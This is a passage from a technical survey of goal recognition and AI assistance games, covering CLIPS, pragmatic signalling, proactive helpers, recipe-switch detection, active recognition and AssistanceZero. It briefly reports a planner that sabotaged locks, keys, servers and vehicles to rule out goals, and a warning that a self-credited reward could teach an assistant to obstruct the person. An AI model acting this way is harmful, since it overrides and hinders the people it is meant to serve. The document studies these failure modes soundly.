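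A helper is usually in a better position, because the person keeps acting and each action is new evidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) defends the rule for robots under partial human control for this reason, and adds that it is quick to compute and that constant questions would probably frustrate people. The argument about new evidence fails when the person stops and waits for the robot. CLIPS cannot ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that later versions should plan over possible future beliefs, so they can judge whether a question is worth asking.

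### Results in the gridworld and the simulated home

The main tests were 30 problems in a gridworld with doors, keys and four gems. A simulated person gave one instruction, in some cases without moving first. The table shows the average probability each method gave to the gem the person wanted and how well it chose keys to fetch or doors to open. Precision is the share of a method's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

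| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

The literal method followed the command as efficiently as possible without considering the goal. When a person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, the literal method fetched one and CLIPS fetched both. CLIPS could not have reached a probability of 1.00, because in some problems the evidence fitted several gems equally well.

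In 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.63 to the true goal, compared with 0.37 for inference from words alone and 0.25 for inference from actions alone. Each problem had between 6 and 12 possible goals.

The low figures for actions alone are largely due to the design of the problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied how much the actions and the instruction revealed, and usually neither was enough without the other. A uniform guess among four gems gives the true one a probability of 0.25, and the few moves before the instruction revealed little by themselves. CLIPS also stopped updating its belief once it had heard the instruction. When the robot kept watching instead, the actions-only version's precision in the gridworld rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. In the simulated home, its plans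 were 3% longer than the original's. Continued watching made CLIPS's own plans there 12% longer, because in one problem the robot and the simulated person got stuck waiting for each other.

Instructions therefore help mainly by reducing observation lag. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a version that watched a person and a robot from outside, with the instruction given before either moved. At the start, the true gem had an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. The figures were 0.65 and 0.55 around the middle of the run, and 0.99 and 0.98 at the end.

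They also reported Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. At the start, the score was 0.09 with the instruction and 0.19 without it. These scores are useful evidence about the probabilities, but they reflect more than calibration. A recogniser that always gave each of the four gems 25% would be perfectly calibrated if the gems were equally common as goals, and would still score 0.19.

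The human figures in the CLIPS study came from 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 of the gridworld problems by selecting every gem they thought likely to be the goal. CLIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of their answers, compared with 0.85 for the median participant. But the scoring gave people a reason to hide their doubts. Someone who selected N gems earned 1/N of a point if the correct gem was among them, so a person who thought one gem even slightly more likely than the rest did best by selecting only that one. Agreement with these answers is therefore weak evidence that CLIPS's probabilities are calibrated.

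Planning ran in close to real time for most steps in the gridworld. In the simulated home, searching for plans sometimes took unpredictably long, so the researchers replaced it with a hand-written formula that counted the remaining items and movements. They also defined the salient actions by hand. CLIPS checks every goal and every possible command, so it would be much slower with thousands of goals or commands. It also has a fixed list of goals, unlike robots that learn new goals from speech.

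### Newer language models on similar tasks

OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023 and has long since replaced it. In the CLIPS tests, it received the rules, the instruction and one picture of the final position, whereas people saw an animation. It misread the pictures, inventing labels and failing to identify which doors blocked which gems. When someone asked for a red key, it treated the red gem as their goal. Its score of 0.29 mostly reflects its failure to read the maze well enough to reason about it.

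Later models did much better when they received the maze as text. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes and wrote 20 problems with clear, incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The table shows how often each model and a group of 52 students identified the person's goal.

| | Two example problems | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
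| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – |

GPT-4o matched people only when it was given more guidance than they were. With 20 problems, the difference between 85% and 80% is one problem. Saad and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, which may have lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. They marked each inferred goal as right or wrong and scored the proposed actions and plans, but they did not test probabilities over the possible goals.

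Models that reason at length can also work from pictures. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 30 mazes with two cooperating players. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.81 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.73, so o3 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

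Their own system, LIRAS, scored 0.78. It uses a small vision-language model to write a PDDL description from the instructions and pictures, then infers the goal with a Bayesian planner. This removes much of the work of describing the world by hand, at least in simple grids. When the rules of the single-player mazes were changed so that each key could open several doors, LIRAS's correlation with people was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for o3.

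Researchers are still designing tests of this kind. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a PDDL description, a plan and sometimes answers to questions, and asks them to name the goals a person left unstated. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3, but they don't seem to have any published scores on the CLIPS problems.

### Acting in order to be understood

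The person modeled in CLIPS mentions parts of the plan at random, whereas real people often choose their words to prevent a particular misunderstanding. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) describes a request for something "from the sofa", where a book and a coat are lying. The speaker probably wants the book, because the room contains other books and "from the sofa" is needed to identify the right one, while someone who wanted the coat could have just asked for it.

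People can choose actions in the same way. A person is pedagogic if they choose actions partly to convey their goal, and a robot is pragmatic if it assumes this when interpreting their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare a pragmatic robot with one that uses inverse optimal control, the usual method of inferring a goal by assuming that a person acts efficiently and without considering any observer.

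They proved that inverse optimal control has a ceiling. Suppose the true goal has k equally good next actions, another goal has m, and the m include all k. If the robot initially gives the true goal probability b, then after seeing one of the k actions it gives that goal:

m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b))

This formula already assumes a perfectly rational person, so greater rationality cannot raise its value. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing. In the earlier block-building example, shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Here k is 1 and m is 2, so a block at the side raised the probability of A from 25% to only 40%, and the robot completed B.

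A pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by reasoning through a short chain of imagined players:

1. A person builds as if alone, choosing at random between equally good moves.
2. A robot interprets moves on that basis and usually, but not always, makes the best reply.
3. A person anticipates this robot's reply and picks the move that leads to the best result.
4. The real robot interprets the real person's move as if the person in step 3 had made it.

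Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. If the robot starts at 25% for A and the imagined robot has a β of 1, it answers a side block with another side block 40% of the time. It answers a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person in step 3 therefore faces these expected values:

| Person's move | If they want A | If they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
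| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone building B without help would have no preference between the two moves. Once they consider how the robot will respond, the top is better, because a block there shows that they want B. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants A. If the person is perfectly rational, that one move makes the robot certain of A, as long as it gave A any probability above zero beforehand.

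The effect depends heavily on how reliably people reason this way. With the values in the table, a side block raises the probability of A from 25% to 99% if the person's β is 10, to 67% if it is 3, and to 40% if it is 1, which is no better than the ceiling. The effect also depends on the imagined robot making occasional mistakes. If that robot always made its best reply, it would build B whatever the person did, so the person would have no reason to prefer either move.

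Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if two further conditions hold. Each goal must have signalling moves that nobody with a different goal would choose, and signalling must not reduce the reward that the pair can achieve. In such games, the QMDP rule's assumption that all doubt vanishes after one step is correct. A program can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

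The first condition rules out many real tasks. A person with two possible moves can't signal one of four gems in a single step, let alone one of a thousand meals. The researchers did not study moves that only narrow down the options, which they leave to future work. They tested the method only in calculations for the block example, so it is unclear whether people would signal this way.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had earlier argued that a pragmatic robot is risky because it may misread people who are not trying to signal. In the block example, suppose a quarter of people want A and the rest want B. A robot using inverse optimal control always builds B, so it is right 75% of the time. If nobody signals, half of those who want B put a block at the side. The pragmatic robot takes this to mean A, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. If everyone signals, it is always right. It is right more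 often than the first robot once more than a third of people signal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only consideration. A pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, so a person who learns how it behaves can get either shape, whereas nobody can get A with the other robot. This is a good argument for a robot that one person uses repeatedly, but a weaker one for a robot that meets strangers, who may have only one chance to make themselves understood.

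CLIPS would face the same limit if the person said nothing, because a joint plan for B can begin with either block. But the person could also say, "Put yours at the side too." Speaking takes little effort, and there are far more distinct sentences than places to put a block, so an instruction can distinguish between goals that a single move leaves ambiguous.

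## Helping before the goal is certain: keys, doors and kitchens

A robot can't always rely on instructions, because someone who is concentrating, or wearing ear protection on a building site, may say nothing. The robot then has to judge from the person's actions when it knows enough to help. Waiting makes its help less useful, but *MindZero* (2026) points out that a helper that settles early on the wrong goal can waste effort working towards it and then have to change course.

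A helper can avoid this choice by never settling on a goal. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested a helper that keeps updating its belief about the person's goal and always works on whatever would save the person the most steps on average.

### Opening doors for an unknown destination

The setting is a grid of rooms with coloured doors. The actor, a simulated person, is walking to a goal inside one of the rooms and needs a key of the matching colour for each door on the way. The helper knows the map and the possible goals, but not which goal is the actor's. It can fetch keys and open doors.

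Its belief has two levels, because the actor's steps say more about the next key or door than about the final destination. Picking up a key and unlocking a door each count as a subtask. For every subtask c, the helper calculates Δ(c), the number of extra steps the actor's path would have added if c were its next aim:

P(c | s) ∝ P(c) · exp(−Δ(c))

Here s is the current state. This is the cost-difference method applied to the next subtask instead of the whole plan. The helper then counts how many extra subtasks the actor would need for each goal g if it did c next, and turns that count into a likelihood in the same way. This gives P(g | c), the probability of the goal given the subtask. The two levels combine as follows:

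P(g | s) = Σ P(g | c) · P(c | s), summed over the subtasks c

Suppose the actor has a 90% chance of heading for a blue key and a 10% chance of heading for a red one. If the probability of the red goal is 85% given the blue key and 20% given the red key, its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 79%.

When the actor or the helper completes a subtask, the actor may change its route, so the helper plans again and uses its latest goal probabilities as the new prior. To set new priors for the subtasks, it looks for the subtask weights that best reproduce its belief about the goals, then exponentiates them and scales them to add up to 1. Exponentiating and scaling the weights flattens the belief. If each of two subtasks served only one goal, a belief of 80% would fall to 65% and certainty would fall to 73%, even though the helper had learned nothing new. Shen and colleagues did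 not test calibration, but their helper is likely to be underconfident just after someone picks up a key or opens a door. In the earlier example of asking or acting, underconfidence did much less harm than overconfidence.

To choose what to do, the helper scores each subtask by the steps it would save the actor:

expected saving(c) = Σ P(g | s) · [C(g) − C(g, once c is done)], summed over the goals g

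C(g) is the lowest cost at which the actor could reach g. Picking up a key often doesn't lower this cost by itself, so the helper searches for the first later subtask that does, such as unlocking the matching door, and counts that saving towards picking up the key. The helper takes one step towards the best subtask, then repeats the whole calculation. Like the QMDP rule, the score doesn't count the value of learning about the goal. It also doesn't count how far the helper has to walk, so the helper may set off for a door that the actor will reach first.

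In an example from Shen and colleagues, the actor wants to reach the red goal and would need 17 steps alone, because it has to collect the blue key and unlock the blue door. Both possible goals start with a probability of 50%. The actor's first few steps lead towards the blue key and away from the other keys, which raises the red goal's probability to about 80%. The helper fetches the blue key and opens the door. The actor sees the open door, changes its route and reaches the goal after 11 steps.

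To save six steps, the helper had to pick the right door, but it did not have to be sure of the goal. Suppose the blue door saves six steps if the actor wants the red goal, the red door saves eight if the actor wants the green goal, and neither door helps with the other goal. At even odds, the red door has the higher expected saving, 4 steps against 3. The blue door becomes the better choice once the red goal's probability passes 57%. Above that threshold, more evidence for the red goal does not change the helper's choice.

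### How much of the saving came from recognition

Shen and colleagues compared the full method with three variants on 500 test problems, each with two to six possible goals. The variants used the same rule for choosing subtasks as the full method. The first did no goal recognition and gave every goal the same probability throughout. The second committed to the most likely goal after the actor had taken six actions, a rule based on *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (2018), which is about stopping opponents from reaching their goals. The third committed to a goal as soon as its probability passed a threshold.

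| Helper | Average steps saved | Problems in which it saved any |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.7 | 65% |
| Commits at a threshold | 12.0 | 62% |
| No recognition | 10.1 | 45% |
| Commits after six actions | 9.9 | 58% |

About three-quarters of the full method's saving therefore did not require recognizing the person's goal. A helper that knows nothing about the destination can still open a door that lies on the way to several goals. But it needs the map and the rule for choosing subtasks, since a simpler helper that carried the nearest key to the nearest door saved only 4.1 steps.

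Recognition seems to have made help more frequent rather than more valuable. In 35% of problems, the full method's help saved the actor no steps. Those problems contributed nothing to the total saving, so the average in the rest must have been at least 21 steps. Without recognition, the helper saved an average of at least 22 steps in the problems where it saved any, but those were fewer than half. Recognition also mattered less with only two possible goals, where the helper without it achieved 92% of the full method's saving, compared with 64% to 71% with three to six goals.

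Given these results, a recogniser's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in an assistance game. If the best action is the same under every likely goal, even a perfect recogniser doesn't improve the assistant's choice.

### Why early commitment fails

The two committing helpers never revise their decision, which leads to mistakes when the path to one goal passes another. In one layout, both goals lie beyond a red door, and reaching the red goal also requires opening a green door. An actor heading for the red goal passes close to the green goal. On that stretch, its behaviour fits the green goal at least as well as the red one, and the threshold helper gives the green goal the higher probability and commits to it. The helper then has no reason to open the green door, which the actor still needs opened. Landmark counting makes the same mistake, but a recogniser that keeps updating can correct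 itself once the actor walks past the green goal.

Shen and colleagues also set the threshold very low, at five percentage points above an equal share of the probability, which is 55% with two goals but only about 22% with six. A helper that commits at 22% will, by its own estimate, be wrong nearly four times out of five. With two goals, the threshold helper did slightly better than the full method, saving 14.5 steps against 14.4. With four, it saved 13.8 against 17.0. The experiment is good evidence against committing early and permanently, but weak evidence against thresholds in general, because a higher threshold, or one that let the helper switch goals later, might have done much better.

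In another test, the actor took a random action some of the time, which made it less predictable. The table shows how many steps the actor needed to reach its goal.

| Chance of a random action | Alone | Full method | No recognition | Threshold | Six actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 63.6 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| 20% | 75.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
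| 30% | 90.6 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| 40% | 112.5 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 64.1 | 84.3 |
| 50% | 143.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 93.1 |

The full method did best at every noise level except 40%, where the threshold helper was slightly better, though Shen and colleagues write that the full method did best at every level. The 40% figure may be a fluke or an error, because it means the threshold helper's actor arrived sooner than it did with less noise. Otherwise, both committing helpers did worse than the helper without recognition whenever the actor made random moves, so acting too firmly on a belief about the goal can be worse than having no belief. With noise, the helper without recognition achieved between 86% and 97% of the full method's saving.

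These results come from simulation, under conditions that favored the helper. Apart from random moves, the actor always took the best route, and the helper's model of the actor was built on that assumption. Random moves also imitate human error poorly, since people's mistakes tend to come from planning too little. The helper could walk through walls, unlike the actor, so it reached keys and doors faster than a real robot would. The actor changed its route when a door opened, but it never expected help or waited for a door to open, so the experiment leaves out people who rely on their assistant.

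### When the cook changes the recipe

In the cases so far, the actor's goal stays the same, but a cook may start a salad, notice some chocolate and decide to make dessert instead. Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) criticised robots that first predict a goal and then plan for it, because this procedure does not adapt when people change their goals. Continuously updating the belief does not fix this on its own. After five actions that were each 20 times as likely for salad as for dessert, a recogniser that started at even odds needs five actions that favour dessert equally strongly to return to even odds.

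The usual remedy is to allow for a switch at every step. Before using a new observation, the recogniser moves a little probability from each goal to the others:

P(gₜ) = Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) · P(gₜ₋₁), summed over the previous goals gₜ₋₁

If there are 30 recipes and a 5% chance of switching at each step, no recipe's probability falls below about 0.17% before the next observation. From there, three actions that are each 20 times as likely under the new recipe as under any other raise the new recipe's probability to about 93%. But the recogniser can never be quite sure which recipe a cook is following, even if the cook has not changed their mind.

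Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, tried to detect when a person switches recipes. Their robot stores known ways to make each of 30 recipes, much like a plan library. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might belong to the current recipe, and adds each new action to all of them. When none of the subsets fits any recipe, the robot infers that the person has switched.

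The robot then works out which earlier actions still matter. Suppose a cook making a salad has fetched nuts and lettuce and now reaches for chocolate. No recipe uses all three, so the robot drops the past action that the fewest recipes share, which is fetching lettuce, and checks again. Nuts and chocolate both belong in a parfait, so it keeps the nuts as evidence. If a cook switches from a stew to a salad but keeps chopping vegetables, which fits both dishes, the robot won't detect the switch until the cook does something that doesn't fit the stew.

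The robot also chooses its own actions partly to find out what the person wants. It counts how many of the recipes that are still possible would use each action, and prefers actions with high counts because they are likely to be useful whatever the recipe is. Nobody can repeat an action in this kitchen, so when the robot does the steps that many recipes share, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. The robot looks three actions ahead and takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose, which is tolerable when the two take turns but slow for someone moving around a kitchen.

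Ghose and colleagues compared their robot with three others. The main baseline, Recursive Bayesian, allows for a switch at every step, as just described, but only watches the cook. The other two act to gain information but assume that the goal never changes. The tests covered all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, with three runs for each, and a run without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average. The cooks were simulated, and some kept to one recipe, some switched once, and some switched once and made mistakes on 10% of their actions.

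With cooks who never switched recipes, the new robot and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess at about the halfway point. With cooks who switched, the new robot identified the second recipe in fewer steps than any baseline, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps. Ghose and colleagues plot the recovery times but don't give the figures. They also describe one demonstration with a physical robot, in which a researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new robot quickly recognized the switch to a fruit parfait and fetched oatmeal, while Recursive Bayesian had trouble updating until the final step. In this demonstration, the robot was counted as correct if the right recipe was among its top three guesses.

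The advantage held up when the cooks made mistakes, which is somewhat surprising, since a mistake can look like a switch. A cook who takes 14 actions with a 10% error rate has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake. Recovering from a false alarm may take this robot little extra work, because it keeps the actions that many recipes share. But we can't tell from the comparison with Recursive Bayesian how much the switch detector contributed, because the new robot also steered the cook towards actions that would reveal the recipe, and Ghose and colleagues did not test either feature without the other. The only people they tested were on the research team. The robot also needs a list that includes both the old recipe and the new one.

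### Acting in order to learn

Most recognisers only watch, but in active goal recognition the observer chooses its own actions partly for what they will reveal. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) modelled an observer with its own task, so watching takes time away from that work. In their preliminary experiments, the best behaviour balanced watching and working. A helper faces the same conflict, since staying near a person may improve its predictions while the useful work is somewhere else.

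The best place to look depends on which observations would distinguish the possible goals. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Shvo and McIlraith (2020) describe an observer that finds the landmarks shared by the fewest goals, then plans how to check whether the actor has reached one of them. If only one destination requires passing the library, a camera there is more useful than one at a crossroads that everybody uses. They tested this on seven simulated tasks with 15 problems each, and measured how much of the actor's plan remained when the observer settled on the right goal. On average, 68% of the plan remained with the active observer and 55% with a passive one. The gain on individual tasks ranged from about 5 to 22 percentage points.

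These figures overstate the benefit for a robot because Shvo and McIlraith did not count the time needed to carry out the observer's plan, such as moving the camera to the library. They acknowledge that recognition might not come earlier if that time were included. Planning and updating together took 1.7 to 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 seconds for the passive recogniser.

An observer can also learn about an actor's goal from not seeing the actor. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) gave an observer a limited field of view in a grid and had it track the actor's position and goal together. Suppose an actor heading for the green goal would have passed a certain spot by now with 90% probability, and an actor heading for the purple goal would never pass it. If the two goals were equally likely at the start and nobody has passed, the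 green goal's probability falls to about 9%. A recogniser that ignores empty views would leave it at 50%. Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of inference to the same observations, and the one that used empty views did better in every setting.

Their observer chose where to go by trying to maximise Σ b(g)², the sum of the squared probabilities it gave to each goal. If those probabilities are calibrated, the sum equals the expected probability that the observer gives to the true goal. But the sum doesn't depend on which goal is true, so an observer that is 99% sure of the wrong goal scores as well as one that is 99% sure of the right one. Active recognition therefore needs calibration as much as helping does.

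Planning far ahead helped little in these tests. In a large grid with three possible goals, an observer succeeded if it gave the true goal a probability above 50% by the end of the run. When the actor started 3 cells away, an observer that planned with a tree search succeeded in 86% of runs, and a simpler observer that always moved towards the actor's most likely position succeeded in 80%. When the actor started 10 cells away, the tree search succeeded in 30% of runs and the simpler observer in 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search, which reached only about four steps ahead in large grids, rarely reached a point where the observer would see the actor. An observer that searched for the actor and followed it, without using empty views as evidence, succeeded in 16% of these runs.

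Observers can also change the world so that the actor has to reveal its goal. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) gives the example of a caregiver whose toddler is running towards both a sand pit and a tall slide. The caregiver stands in the middle of the path, so the child has to turn one way or the other. The observer in the paper may block a route only if the actor can still reach every goal by a route as short as before. This can help where the threshold helper failed. If one of the shortest routes to goal B passes through goal A, the observer can close it as long as another equally short route remains, and an actor who still heads for A then reveals that A is its goal. The observer has to reach the blocking point in time, so a nearby barrier can be a better choice than a more useful one farther away.

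Unless its actions are restricted, an observer can become certain of a goal by making the others impossible. Shvo and McIlraith tested this by letting their observer change locks, steal keys, shut down servers and break vehicles. The planner chose these actions over looking whenever it could, because looking might not rule anything out, whereas the observer can rule out a goal that nobody can reach. They prevented this by removing every observer action that affects a landmark of any goal. An assistant cannot adopt that rule, because it would forbid helpful actions such as opening a door for someone. In an assistance game, the shared reward discourages sabotage instead, because locking a door lowers the reward under every goal that lies behind it. But the assistant considers that loss only for goals on its list, and weights it by the probability it gives each one.

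## A learned goal predictor inside an assistance game

Every helper described so far chooses from a list of goals, whether two destinations or a thousand meals. But in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes of different materials, there are too many possible houses to list every one a player might want to build. Laidlaw and colleagues made an assistant for this task, called AssistanceZero, that uses a neural network to predict the finished house and plans how to help based on those predictions.

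Their benchmark, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, but both the person and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them. Each has more than 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment. They share a score, which goes up by 1 when an action brings the grid closer to the blueprint and down by 1 when an action takes it further away. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training to use for testing.

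### Predicting the house one block at a time

The game has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for the assistant to apply Bayes' rule to each one. The provably efficient algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't help either, because their running time grows with the number of possible goals.

AssistanceZero predicts the block type at each position separately. With 1,100 positions and 10 block types, this takes 11,000 probabilities, which a network can produce in one pass. These probabilities are enough to score an action, because the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that position. If the network gives a position a 70% chance of stone and a 30% chance of air, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

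The network predicts each block separately, so its predictions don't show which blocks go together. Suppose a ten-block wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The network correctly gives each position a 50% chance of stone. But treating the ten predictions as independent would give the wall only a 0.2% chance of being all one material. The assistant therefore cannot tell from these predictions that there are two likely walls, so it cannot show the person both and ask which is right.

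This does little harm in Minecraft, because the network makes new predictions after every action. Once the person places one stone block, it can predict stone along the whole wall. The approach would work less well if the reward did not add up block by block. Flour is no use for pancakes without eggs, so a kitchen assistant needs to estimate how likely the person is to need both. If each has a 50% chance of being needed, the chance that both are needed could be anything from 0% to 50%.

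### Four outputs and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. To do this, it has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. A building assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It has a memory of the episode so far and four outputs, called heads:

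| Head | What it predicts | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The assistant's best next action | The actions the search favoured |
| Value | Total future reward | The reward that followed |
| Goal | The block type at each position | The blueprint |
| Human action | The person's next action | What the person did |

Each simulation in the search has five steps:

1. Choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history so far, Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, and π is the policy head's probability for a. N(h) counts the simulations that have chosen an action at this point, and N(h, a) counts those that chose a. The second term favours actions that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
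2. Draw the person's action from the human-action head and work out the new state.
3. Estimate the reward from the goal head.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then run the network there and use the value head to estimate the remaining reward.
5. Update Q for every action along the way.

The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. Laidlaw and colleagues ran 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in tests.

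In step 3, the search scores the assistant's block using the goal prediction from before the person's reply, and the person's block using the prediction from after it. This is because only the person's action carries information about the blueprint. CLIPS does not treat a robot's own actions as evidence for the same reason. The search also runs the network again at each new simulated situation, so the goal predictions change as the simulated person acts. In principle, the search can therefore score an action higher for leading the person to reveal more, which the QMDP rule cannot do.

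Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = λ₁ · KL(search ‖ policy) + λ₂ · (value − actual return)² − λ₃ · log p(blueprint | h) − λ₄ · log p(human action | h) + λ₅ · KL(new goal prediction ‖ old goal prediction)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the λs are weights. The first four terms train the four heads. The fifth keeps the goal head's predictions close to those it made when the program collected the data, to stop it from overfitting to the most recent houses. Without this term, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap. Without the network's memory, the share fell to about zero.

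The third term matters most for the assistant's belief. It encourages the network to output calibrated probabilities, but only for houses and builders like those in training. Laidlaw and colleagues report no test of calibration on new houses or with real people. The term also requires the blueprint for every training episode. This was available because they trained the assistant for about 8 million time steps with a simulated person, whose program was given the blueprint.

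### Results with simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without separately predicting the goal. The table shows averages with a simulated person who imitates recorded players. The person's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
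|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO probably failed because the reward was too noisy. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, and the shared reward also rises and falls with the person's actions. The clearest pattern in the reward was that building lost points, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

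The best version of PPO received a reward only for its own actions, and extra training in choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because it may teach the assistant to stop the person from acting and do the work itself. Suppose the person would place six correct blocks and the assistant four in the same time, but the assistant could place seven by standing in the person's way, leaving the person with none. Under a shared reward, cooperating earns 10 points and obstructing earns 7. If the reward counts only the assistant's blocks, cooperating earns 4 and obstructing still earns 7. The share of the house built by the assistant would be a bad training target for the same reason.

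Removing the search after training made no difference to the results, so a single pass through the network is enough to choose an action. Even with the search, about 20 simulations per action ran in real time on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, which is fast enough to keep up with someone building. Laidlaw and colleagues don't give a time in seconds. Unlike the cost-difference method, which plans while the person waits, AssistanceZero does most of its planning during training.

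They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation, this time using a more realistic simulated person who needed 245 actions to build alone. One assistant predicted the builder's next action, like autocomplete in a code editor, and reduced that number to 240. The other had further training on recordings of an experienced player helping someone build, and reduced it to 241. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. The expert recordings covered only nine episodes, so this is weak evidence about how well imitation would work with plenty of data.

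### Sixteen people and a blueprint

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the imitation assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert. The order varied, and they weren't told which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

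Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it built something wrong and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it removed other incorrect ones too. An assistance game should produce this behaviour, because breaking a block both fixes a mistake and gives evidence about the goal. The expert could not see the blueprint either, so the expert's higher rating must come from better inference, better building or both. The participants had already practised building their house, which may have made them more predictable than someone deciding what to build as they go.

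### Do people build the way a planner would?

A designer needs a human model to train an assistant in simulation, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The comparison is also relevant to the central assumption of plan recognition, that people act roughly as a planner with the same goal would. Two models maximised reward. One, trained with PPO, approximated the Boltzmann-rational model, and the other used AlphaZero. Three were neural networks that imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with search, using a method called piKL. The table shows the best imitation and piKL models beside the reward-maximising ones.

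| Human model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's next action, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, 6.85 to about 0.1% and 12.23 to about 0.0005%. A model that gave 20,000 actions equal probability would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing.

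Part of this failure may come from how the models were trained, so it may be weaker evidence against plan recognition than it looks. A house can be built in a huge number of equally efficient orders. A true Boltzmann-rational model would spread its probability over all of them, while a policy trained by trial and error may settle on one and give the rest very low probability. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned piKL to match people but describe no such tuning for the reward-maximising models. Cross-entropy also measures how well a model predicts each action, while a recogniser only needs to compare the action's probability under different goals. If a model gives a person's action a probability of 0.1% under the right house and 0.0001% under another, both predictions are poor, but the action still favours the right house by a thousand to one.

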